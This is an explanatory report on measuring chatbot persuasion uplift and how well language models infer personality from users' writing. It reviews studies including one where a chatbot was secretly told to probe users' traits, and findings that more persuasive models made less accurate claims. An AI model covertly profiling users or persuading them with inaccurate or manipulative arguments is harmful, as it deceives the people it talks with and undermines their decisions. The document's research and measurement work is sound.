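# Measuring how much a chatbot's persuasion depends on reading its user's personality

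## What is persuasion uplift, and when is a measurement of it valid?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn to write and converse from enormous amounts of text. They can argue for a position as readily as they answer a question, and researchers now run experiments in which a chatbot tries to change a volunteer's mind about a policy, an investment or a charity. One worry behind these experiments is that a chatbot might infer from people's writing whether they are, say, anxious or outgoing, and then pick the arguments that work best on people with that personality. To test this, an experimenter has to measure how much people change their minds and how accurately the chatbot infers their personalities, and both measurements are easy to get wrong.

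### Uplift as a difference between two groups

Persuasion uplift is the average change in belief or behaviour that an AI system causes, compared with a stated alternative. The comparison matters because people's answers drift anyway. A person who answers the same question twice in ten minutes may think harder the second time, or may guess what the experimenter hopes to find and oblige (a demand effect). So researchers assign people at random to a treatment group, which talks with the AI, and a control group, which gets something else. Then they subtract:

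uplift = average final score of the treatment group − average final score of the control group

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand. If they differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the conversation is the likely cause.

Suppose 1,000 people are split into two groups and rate their agreement with a sugar tax from 0 to 100. Both groups start at an average of 50. The treatment group talks with a chatbot that argues for the tax and ends at 62. The control group chats about something neutral and ends at 54. The uplift is 8 points, which is the treatment group's 12-point rise minus the control group's 4-point rise. A before-and-after comparison of the treatment group alone would overstate the chatbot's effect by 4 points, because the control group rose that much without hearing any argument. The uplift is an average, so the chatbot may have moved everyone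 by 8 points, or moved a fifth of the group by 40 points and the rest not at all.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this definition in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. In the third experiment, the unmodified commercial models moved opinion by about 8.6 to 11.8 points relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. The same system would have a different uplift if it were compared with something else, such as a written message or champion debaters, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

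*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how loosely organisations use the word "uplift". The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model. The guidelines also point out that the word implies improvement, but persuasion uplift measures movement towards whatever position the system argued for, whether good or bad, and it can be zero or negative.

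The tailoring effect is the part of uplift that comes from fitting the message to the individual. To measure it, the sugar tax experiment needs a third group, who talk with the same chatbot after it has received a profile of each person. If this group ends at 63, the total uplift of the tailored chatbot is 9 points (63 − 54) and the tailoring effect is 1 point (63 − 62). The total would be a very poor measure of the danger of profiling, because the chatbot produces 8 of the 9 points without a profile.

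Those invented proportions are fairly close to real ones. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models information about the user, which added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No single method of personalising added more than 1 point. These models received users' existing opinions, their written reasons and some demographic and political facts, but no personality scores, so the result applies to tailoring in general rather than to personality specifically.

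Detecting a small effect takes a large experiment. If final scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment with about 150 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 8 points at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a tailoring effect of 1 point takes about 9,800 people per group, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the effect. Adjusting for people's starting opinions lowers both numbers but doesn't change their ratio of 64 to 1. A study with a few hundred participants can therefore be large enough to show that a chatbot persuades people but far too small to show whether tailoring helped.

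### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on persuasion and computers, takes its working definition of persuasion from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe: a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication while that person remains free to choose. This excludes threats at gunpoint but includes manipulation, at least as El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the terms in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They treat persuasion as an umbrella term for both rational persuasion, which uses facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief.

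Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, in which manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people or puts pressure on them. Each family fits some cases better than others. If manipulation has to be hidden, for instance, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the victim almost always notices them.

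An uplift of 8 points could come from accurate figures or invented ones. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of their models' factual claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Measuring manipulation therefore requires examining the conversations as well as the scores, which is why *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates efficacy (how much people change) from propensity (how often the system uses manipulative tactics).

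Tailoring can be acceptable or objectionable. A car salesman who shows a cautious customer the safety ratings first is doing the job well. A chatbot that stokes the fears of someone whose messages suggest anxiety would be acting wrongly by most of these accounts. The tailoring effect might be 1 point in both cases, so its size alone doesn't distinguish them.

### Personality scores, reliability and validity

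Most research on personality and persuasion uses the Big Five, which describes people by their scores on five continuous scales. Openness is curiosity and willingness to entertain new ideas; conscientiousness is self-control and diligence; extraversion is energy and sociability; agreeableness is kindness and cooperativeness; neuroticism is a tendency toward worry and low mood, and its opposite is emotional stability. Psychologists usually measure these traits with a questionnaire on which people rate how well statements describe them. An inferred profile is one in which a model assigns the scores from a person's text instead of a questionnaire.

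Whether such a score is any good breaks down into several separate matters, all of which have counterparts in ordinary life.

| Term | What it asks of a score | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does it stay the same when nothing has changed? | A bathroom scale that shows 70, 74 and 67 kg within one minute is unreliable |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with an established measure of the same thing? | A new ear thermometer should read close to a hospital one |
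| Discriminant validity | Does it stay distinct from measures of other things? | A maths exam full of long word problems may rank pupils by how well they read |
| Criterion validity | Does it predict something outside the test? | High marks in a driving test should go with fewer accidents |
| External validity | Does the result hold for other people, places and times? | A car can burn far more fuel in winter traffic than on the test track |

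Researchers usually report convergent validity as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two measures have no linear relation and 1 when they line up perfectly. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a profile with a reliability of 0.5 can reach an r of at most about 0.71. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, though, because a model could give the same person the same wrong extraversion score every time.

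Psychologists call extraversion a construct, meaning an attribute that they can't observe directly and must infer from signs. Construct validity is the extent to which a score captures the construct it is meant to. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick describes two threats to it. A measure can be too narrow, as when a profile based on work emails misses how someone behaves among friends. It can also include things that don't belong, as when a model scores people as open-minded because they have a large vocabulary. Messick thought both threats were present in every assessment.

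He also insisted that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. Three American professional bodies, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), have jointly published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The *Standards* similarly define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation for a particular use. On that view, an inferred profile could be good enough for comparing the average extraversion of two large groups but not nearly good enough for choosing what to say to one person.

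### Validity theory in AI evaluation

During 2025 and 2026, several groups argued that people who test AI systems should adopt this way of thinking. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have worked on for over fifty years. They distinguish four levels. The first is the background concept, the loose cluster of meanings around a word. The second is the systematised concept, one explicit definition drawn from that cluster. The third is the instruments that put the definition into practice, and the fourth is the measurements themselves. They object that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to an instrument, so nobody can be sure what the numbers measure.

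Persuasion experiments are open to the same complaint, because "persuaded" can mean that people report a new opinion right after the conversation, still hold it a month later, or act on it. An experimenter who has participants rate their opinion on a slider right after the conversation is using the first definition, even if they never deliberately chose it. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants after a month, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained, so the uplift was less than half as large under the second definition.

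*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts with the claim that a measurement is meant to support. Solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is fair evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs. An imperfect measurement can still support a modest claim. An uplift of 8 points among paid survey participants is good evidence about similar participants on the same day, but poor evidence about an election.

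*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. It reports that more than half relied on a contested definition or none, and slightly under half had no validation at all. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls for evaluators to apply the formal statistical models of measurement theory to test results, rather than only adopt new vocabulary.

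For randomised experiments, the 2026 guidelines on AI trials add internal validity, meaning that the AI caused the difference between groups. Control participants can undermine it by opening another chatbot in a second browser tab, as can a developer who updates the model halfway through. The guidelines call a trial that has internal validity but lacks construct validity "a credible answer to the wrong question". They also recommend a standard wording for results that requires experimenters to state the population, the AI condition, the size of the effect with its interval, the outcome, the alternative and the period. Many loose claims about persuasive AI could not be restated in that form. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that studies which follow them turn out better; the argument for them rests on the record of similar rules in medicine and psychology.

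### From a person's text to a changed decision

The worry about personality-based persuasion is really a chain of five claims:

1. What people write reveals their traits.
2. A model can use those traits to guide what it says.
3. The resulting message changes belief more than an untailored one would.
4. The change in belief changes behaviour.
5. All this happens in ordinary use, outside an experiment.

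Support for one link is not support for the next, and even separate support for every link may fall short. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, puts this as a principle. Write Warr(C) for "there is sufficient warrant for inference C", and C₂∘C₁ for the inference that runs C₁ first and then C₂. Then

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂∘C₁)

that is, good grounds for each step do not guarantee good grounds for the two together. For the steps to join, the first has to end where the second begins, with the same object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or else someone has to supply evidence that bridges the difference.

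One study might find that a model's extraversion scores from student essays agree fairly well with a questionnaire, and another that advertisements written for extraverts sell better to people whom a questionnaire identified as extraverts. Together, these studies would not show that a chatbot can sell more by reading its users' messages, because the second identified extraverts by questionnaire and the first used essays, not chat messages. Using the word "extraversion" in both studies hides this difference. In a real legal example from Reynolds, vendors advertised research tools as free of invented answers because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found such errors on more than 17% of queries.

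*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested the fourth link directly. AI models argued for real petitions, and the researchers recorded both opinions and signatures. Conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 experimental conditions of the first study and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies of the second. Supplying information about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for gaining signatures.

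Fifteen and eight data points are few, and a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The result can't rule out a moderate relation between opinion change and behavior, but it does weaken the case for assuming a strong one. An experiment that finds a small effect of tailoring on opinion therefore doesn't show whether its effect on behavior is small or large. The pattern across people also suggests that the two aren't strongly related, since opinion moved mostly among those who had not supported the petition and signing rose mostly among those who already did.

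Participants in both studies were paid for their attention, so the results may not hold in ordinary use. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its own experiments, Helen King (2026) also cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

An experimenter can measure the effect of tailoring without testing every link between personality and persuasion. One group talks to a chatbot that has access to their earlier messages, another talks to the same chatbot without that access, and the experimenter compares the groups' final opinions. Any difference beyond chance is a tailoring effect, however the chatbot used the messages. Salaudeen and colleagues allow that a score that reliably predicts an outcome can be useful even while people dispute what it measures. This experiment may therefore be enough for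 someone who only wants to know whether access to old messages makes a chatbot more persuasive. It would not show that personality caused the effect, because old messages also reveal a person's opinions, age, job and worries. Attributing the effect to personality requires evidence for the first link, that a model can read traits from text at all.

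## How accurately can a model read personality from what people write?

Researchers test this by comparing the personality profile a model infers from a person's writing or speech with that person's scores on a personality questionnaire. The correlation is close to zero in some experiments and reaches 0.72 for one trait in another. Much of that difference depends on whether participants were prompted to talk about themselves and whether the model had already been trained on other people's questionnaire answers.

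### How a model produces a profile

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate the writer's personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave Facebook posts to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and told the models to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait, answering with numbers only. The models could process only a limited amount of text at once, so Peters and Matz submitted 20 posts at a time and averaged the scores. They also asked for each rating three times to smooth out random variation.

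In zero-shot prompting, the model gets no examples of texts with the correct scores attached. Researchers can add detail to the prompt. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* uses a prompt that breaks each trait into narrower ones, such as anxiety, hostility and impulsiveness for neuroticism. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model comments on the person's tone and wording before it gives scores.

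Another method starts from embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers take people whose questionnaire scores they already have and fit a formula to them:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the numbers in a person's embedding, and the b's are weights chosen to bring the predictions as close as possible to the questionnaire scores. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072 numbers per text. With only a few hundred participants, a formula with that many weights could match every participant's score by coincidence and then predict poorly for new people, so researchers often use ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

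Fine-tuning changes the language model itself by continuing its training on pairs of texts and questionnaire scores, so that its output moves closer to those scores. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. With any of these trained methods, researchers have to keep some participants out of the training data to use as a test set.

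A prompted model has only the general associations between language and personality that it learned in its original training. A model trained on questionnaire scores can also use patterns that correlate with high scores in one dataset, even if they are unrelated to personality.

The questionnaire can also be wrong, since it records how people see themselves. Someone who feels well organised but keeps writing about missed deadlines may get a low conscientiousness score from the model, and the researchers will count that as the model's error.

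### Correlation, average error and percentage correct

Researchers grade these profiles in several ways, and the grades can contradict each other. Suppose five people fill in a questionnaire, and two models score their extraversion from 1 to 5:

| | Questionnaire | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Person 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Person 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
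| Person 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation with questionnaire | | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average error | | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Exactly right | | 0% | 40% |

Model A ranks everyone correctly on extraversion but scores them all a point too low. Correlation ignores this constant shift. Model B gives nearly everyone a 3, so its scores are often right or close, but they don't show who is more extraverted than whom. Average error and percentage correct still reward Model B's guesses because they are near the middle of the scale, where most people are.

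Both patterns appear in real studies. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), GPT-4 scored people after a chat, and its neuroticism scores averaged roughly one and a half points too low on a five-point scale. Yet in one group, its neuroticism scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.64, the highest correlation in the study.

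In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini scored openness with an average error of 0.54 points, the smallest for any trait. But the participants barely differed in openness. The standard deviation of their questionnaire scores was 0.63, according to a follow-up on the same people, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026). Giving every participant the average score would therefore have produced a root-mean-square error (which counts large mistakes more heavily) of 0.63, lower than the model's 0.73.

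The 2025 study also sorted the scores into low, moderate and high. In most conditions, more than 70% of the model's answers were in the right category or the one next to it. That sounds respectable until one notices that a model which always answered "moderate" would score 100%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

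Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues found no kappa above 0.06 when they compared the models on the five traits.

Correlation is the best of these measures for judging how well a model tells people apart, but it is easier to picture when converted into the chance that the model correctly identifies which of two randomly chosen people is higher on the trait. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. A correlation of 0.12 gives 54%, 0.29 gives 59%, 0.44 gives about 65% and 0.72 gives 76%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

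### From Facebook posts to conversations

Peters and Matz drew posts from MyPersonality, a Facebook application whose users took real personality tests and could donate their profiles to research. They sampled 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and used each person's latest 200 posts, about 3,400 words per person. The model's estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, with a range from 0.22 to 0.33. This was notable in 2023 because it roughly matched earlier models that researchers had trained specifically for the task.

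A chatbot can ask questions instead of relying on old posts. In February 2024, Peters, Cerf and Matz recruited 600 Americans, 566 of whom remained in the final sample, and had each exchange 15 messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4. They randomly assigned participants to one of three versions. The first was told to find out the user's Big Five traits through natural conversation without revealing that it was doing so, the second was told to get to know the user as if meeting them for the first time, and the third had only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. Afterwards, everyone filled in a 60-item questionnaire, and GPT-4 scored the transcripts.

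The average correlation was 0.443 when the chatbot probed for personality, 0.218 when it tried to get to know the user and 0.117 when it acted as a plain assistant. The experimenters also told half the participants to have a real conversation and the other half to use the chatbot however they liked, but these instructions made no significant difference.

Peters and colleagues assigned the versions at random and kept the scoring model and the questionnaire the same, so the chatbot's questions very probably caused the difference between 0.443 and 0.117. The figures for single traits are much less certain because each of the six groups had fewer than 100 people. In the group closest to everyday use, where participants used a plain assistant however they liked, the correlations ranged from 0.018 for openness to 0.193 for neuroticism, and all five 95% intervals included zero. On the looser one-sided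 test that the experimenters used, agreeableness and neuroticism were just above chance.

The participants were chatting to pass the time because they were paid to. Peters and colleagues point out that a person with a genuine need might reveal more about their life, and that 15 messages aren't many.

### Thought streams and video diaries

The most favourable results for prompting come from people who talk freely about their inner lives. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026), Wright, Ringwald and colleagues studied one sample of people who spoke whatever came into their minds and another who recorded daily video diaries. Seven commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude, scored the transcripts for the Big Five without training on the participants' questionnaires. The models differed in accuracy, and the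 average of their scores agreed with self-reports better than any single model's did. Averaging tends to help because the models' errors partly cancel out.

Wright and colleagues compared the agreement with three benchmarks: how well people's self-ratings match ratings by others who know them, how well those self-ratings match short surveys they answer repeatedly in daily life, and how well purpose-built machine-learning models had done. They report that the AI scores did as well as or better than these benchmarks.

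The comparison with human acquaintances has attracted the most attention. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. But according to the same announcement, the study, which had more than 160 participants, did not test the models against judgments by friends or family. The comparison instead uses figures for how well acquaintances usually do, which come from other people in other circumstances. This is reasonable evidence that the models are in the same range as a friend, but weak evidence that they are better.

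The text in such studies is also unusually revealing. In a follow-up from the same team, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, participants had about a minute to describe the most significant event of their day, including who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Entries averaged only 120 words, but how a person behaves around others and what upsets them is more or less what a personality questionnaire covers. A couple of weeks of such entries could easily contain more of this information than a year of requests for help with spreadsheets.

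### Interviews and the correlation of 0.718

Interviews about stressful experiences should also reveal personality, so the results of a 2025 study from Kent State University are puzzling. Zhu, Jin and Coifman used 518 interviews in which American adults talked about the previous day, difficult events and how they coped. All the participants had filled in the BFI-10, a questionnaire with only two questions per trait. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 Mini, a version of Meta's Llama and a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek.

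The highest correlation was 0.27, for a single question about whether the person tends to be lazy. In the main comparison of the three models, the highest correlation for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded 0.15. Chain-of-thought prompting did not help.

In a separate test, the researchers varied how much of each interview the model received. With only the first 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06. With the first 1,000 words, agreeableness and conscientiousness reached about 0.22 and 0.21. The full transcripts, nearly 3,000 words on average, did not improve the correlations further.

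In the 2026 follow-up, Zhu and colleagues prompted a newer model, GPT-5 mini, with the same interviews, but its predictions were still weak, with a best correlation of 0.158. They then trained models on data from 80% of the participants and tested them on the remaining 20%. Ridge regression on embeddings reached correlations of 0.568 for conscientiousness and 0.531 for agreeableness. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.718 and 0.631 in the better of two training runs.

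The figure of 0.718 rests on about 104 people. The usual way to find its margin of error is Fisher's transformation, which turns r into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.718/0.282) ≈ 0.90

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√101 ≈ 0.10, so the 95% interval for z runs from about 0.71 to 1.10. The corresponding interval for the correlation is 0.61 to 0.80. Even the lower end is far above what prompting achieved.

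That interval accounts only for chance in who was in the test set. It leaves out the variation between training runs, which was large for some traits. With identical settings, the correlation for extraversion was 0.389 in one run and 0.172 in the other. The interval also doesn't account for 0.718 being the highest of many correlations in the paper. The correlation for openness was slightly negative in both runs. Averaged over all five traits, the fine-tuned models reached 0.41 and 0.36, no better than GPT-4 without fine-tuning when it could ask its own questions.

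The average also fits better with other work on interviews. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke trained InterviewBERT on more than 3 million job-interview transcripts and got an average correlation of 0.37 on a related set of traits. By comparison, 0.718 for one trait after training on 414 people is surprisingly high.

### Did the model recognise the person or the group?

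One possible explanation is how the Kent State team assembled its data. The original pool of 555 people came from five separate studies: 103 firefighters, 61 patients with multiple sclerosis, 254 people recruited after an injury or traumatic event, 84 first-year students and 53 adults from the community. Interviewers asked each group different questions. Firefighters talked about being firefighters, so a model could easily tell which study they belonged to. If firefighters on average rate themselves as more conscientious than students, a model could score well by learning to recognise firefighters, even if it couldn't tell which firefighters were more conscientious than others.

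Language models can infer group membership from much subtler clues. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed the messages in which users described themselves. A model still identified users' country with an F1 score of 0.86 and their gender with a score of 0.76. F1 combines the share of actual cases a model finds with the share of its guesses that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The model relied heavily on stereotypes, such as treating technical talk as male, and so misclassified half of the women as men.

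If a model recognised every group and gave each member the group's average, its correlation would equal the square root of the share of variance that lies between groups. To reach the published 0.718 this way, about 52% of the variance in conscientiousness would have to lie between groups, far more than ordinary group differences produce. With two equally large groups half a standard deviation apart, only about 6% of the variance would lie between them, and the correlation among members of the same group would still have to be about 0.70 to produce the published figure.

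So the objection matters only if the groups differed enormously, and there are some signs that they might have. The conscientiousness scores had a standard deviation of 1.30, about what you would get if every possible score from 1 to 5 were equally common. Personality scores normally cluster much more. A mixture of groups with very different averages could produce such a flat spread, but so could slight differences in how the five studies scored the questionnaire. If 40% of the variance were between groups, a model would need a correlation of only about 0.44 within groups to reach 0.718 overall.

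The effect of sample size points in the same direction. When Zhu and colleagues trained a ridge regression on embeddings from just 82 people, it reached 0.581 for conscientiousness, but with all 414 it fell to 0.476. A model needs few examples to learn a crude distinction such as firefighter or student, but probably needs more to learn subtle differences between individuals. It is also plausible, as the researchers suggest, that the drop partly reflects a penalty on the weights that they did not adjust to the amount of data.

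The ranking of the traits is also odd, because conscientiousness was the easiest trait to read in these interviews but, on average, the hardest for the probing chatbot of Peters, Cerf and Matz.

None of this proves that the model relied on differences between groups. Zhu and colleagues could check by calculating the correlations separately within each study, or by training on four of the studies and testing on the fifth. For the separate correlations, they would have to rotate the test set so that every participant served in it once, because a fifth of the 61 patients is only about 12 people. Until someone runs one of these checks, 0.718 is best treated as the model's accuracy on this mixture of people and questions, and a poor guide to how well it would tell two students apart.

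### What real ChatGPT histories reveal

All the participants so far wrote or spoke for their friends or for researchers. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 users in the United States and Britain, or about 93 per person. The users also took a personality test. The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three classes on each trait.

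GeekWeek's *Piszesz z ChatGPT?* reports accuracy from 35.0% to 61.8%, depending on the data. Random guessing among three classes is right a third of the time, so the bottom of that range is barely better than chance. The top is harder to interpret because the classes were probably uneven. If 55% of people fall into the middle class for some trait, a model can be right 55% of the time by always answering "middle". With equally large classes and roughly normal scores, an accuracy of 61.8% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.75, which seems less likely because it is slightly above even the 0.718 for conscientiousness in the interviews.

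Cögendez and colleagues also report improvements over a baseline. The largest they highlight is +44%, for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection. This must be a relative improvement, because adding 44 percentage points to a baseline of 33.3% would give 77%, and no accuracy in the study exceeded 61.8%. With that baseline, a 44% relative improvement gives an accuracy of 48%, a gain of about 15 percentage points. The baseline could have been higher, but at most about 43% (61.8/1.44), so the gain was at most 19 points.

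With classes of equal size, 48% accuracy would correspond to a correlation of about 0.47, similar to what GPT-4 achieved when it probed for personality, and the lowest accuracy, 35.0%, would correspond to about 0.06. The 48% was a standout result for one trait in one kind of conversation, and the researchers found better-than-random accuracy only "in multiple cases".

News reports of the study disagree about which traits were easiest to predict, probably because of this difference between raw accuracy and improvement over guessing. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, names agreeableness and emotional stability as the easiest and conscientiousness as the hardest. Infobae's *¿La inteligencia artificial puede deducir la personalidad de los usuarios?* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism as the easiest. Emotional stability is neuroticism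 reversed, so the reports differ on whether the other easy trait is agreeableness or extraversion. Uneven classes would explain this, because a model can predict a trait with high accuracy but little improvement over guessing when most people fall in the same class.

According to both reports, longer histories improved the predictions. The topic mattered too. Zufferey told reporters that people who talk to a chatbot about their relationships reveal more about their extraversion, while those who talk about religion reveal more about their conscientiousness because religion tends to raise questions of duty.

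### Why the results differ so much

The studies that report correlations for all five traits can be compared. The interview figures are simple averages of the published correlations.

| Study | Text | Method | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook posts | Prompting | 0.29 |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a probing bot | Prompting | 0.44 |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a bot getting acquainted | Prompting | 0.22 |
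| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a plain assistant | Prompting | 0.12 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Interviews | Prompting | 0.01 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Interviews | Ridge regression on embeddings | 0.33 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Interviews | Fine-tuning | 0.36 and 0.41 |

The evidence is best for getting people to talk about themselves, because Peters, Cerf and Matz varied this in a randomised experiment. Doing so nearly quadrupled the average correlation.

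Training on questionnaire scores also made a large difference in the interviews, though some of that difference may reflect group membership. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* supports the general pattern. It compares several ways of scoring people's written answers, and agreement with self-reports was worst for zero-shot prompting and best for fine-tuned models. When the researchers trained models to predict direct ratings of the answers, the average correlation rose to 0.83, so a model can learn to reproduce a judgment of a text quite closely. Much of the remaining error in predicting self-reports probably arises because the text contains only part of what people know about themselves.

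If that is right, using a stronger model will help only to a limited extent. GPT-5 mini did no better on the interviews than its predecessor, but it is a small model from August 2025, and Cögendez and colleagues used a much weaker one. Larger models might well infer more about personality from the same chats, particularly from histories that go back years.

The contrast between Wright's diaries and the Kent State interviews is the hardest to explain. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unconstrained speech reveals more than answers to set questions. Wright and colleagues also averaged seven models, while the Kent State team used a very short questionnaire, whose noise lowers any correlation. An internal consistency of about 0.69, which Zhu and colleagues report for conscientiousness, would lower a true correlation of 0.50 only to about 0.42, but prompting reached just 0.158. Something about those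 interviews or their scores must account for the rest.

Everyday chats contain plenty of personal information, though often not the kind that directly measures personality. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about users, and researchers who examined 2,050 of these notes from 80 people found psychological content in about half, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT crea el 96% de los perfiles psicológicos que guarda* (2026). Of those, 73% recorded something the person wanted, which is not a direct measure of a trait such as neuroticism, and only 14% recorded an emotion. The notes reflect what OpenAI's system saves as well as what people write.

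For ordinary use, a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 is a reasonable estimate after a short exchange, and perhaps considerably more for people who confide in a chatbot over months. A chatbot's operator can change this accuracy by changing its instructions, without a better model or more data. In the experiment by Peters, Cerf and Matz, the probing chatbot differed from the plain assistant by a few sentences of hidden instructions, and participants rated conversations with it as more natural and humanlike.

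## Do personality scores inferred from text meet psychometric standards?

A profile can agree fairly well with a questionnaire and still be a poor measure of personality. It may mix up two traits, change with the topics the person wrote about that week, or predict nothing about their behavior. Psychologists check questionnaires for these faults, and since 2023 several teams have run the same checks on scores inferred from text.

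The fullest early attempt to test personality scores inferred from text began when Jinyan Fan, a psychologist at Auburn University, learned that an old college friend had co-founded Juji, a company whose chatbot inferred people's personalities. Fan asked what evidence showed that the scores measured personality. The answer was "Not much", according to Auburn University's *How well can an AI chatbot measure your personality?*

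Fan and colleagues (2023) had 1,444 undergraduates fill in a 300-item questionnaire and talk with Juji's chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes. They trained models to predict the questionnaire scores from features of the students' language. In the test sample, the inferred scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.48 on average, slightly higher than the correlation for GPT-4 when it probed for personality. The students were mostly young women. Lubag (2024), in *Understanding ourselves through AI*, also points out that the chatbot's questions weren't designed to reveal personality. A correlation of 0.48 is good convergent validity by the usual standards, but the inferred scores did less well on the other checks.

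### Reliability: the same text or the same person

Reliability can mean that a model gives similar scores when it rates the same text twice, or when it rates two different texts by the same person. Only the second kind can show that the score reflects something lasting about the person.

Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, took two years of Facebook posts from 1,214 Italians and had Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o score each person's posts from each year ten times. Agreement between single runs on the same posts was 0.90 to 0.98 for Gemini and 0.64 to 0.89 for GPT-4o, where 1 means identical scores. Averaging ten runs raised agreement to at least 0.947 for both models. Scores were less consistent from one year to the next. Even after the researchers averaged the two models' scores, the correlation between years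 ranged from 0.44 for conscientiousness to 0.60 for openness.

Zhu and colleagues likewise found that repeated runs on the same interviews agreed closely, even though the scores barely matched the questionnaire. They called this agreement "test–retest reliability", a term psychologists normally use for testing the same person again.

More text helps. If k years of posts are equally informative and the trait doesn't change, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their combined score:

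reliability of k years = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

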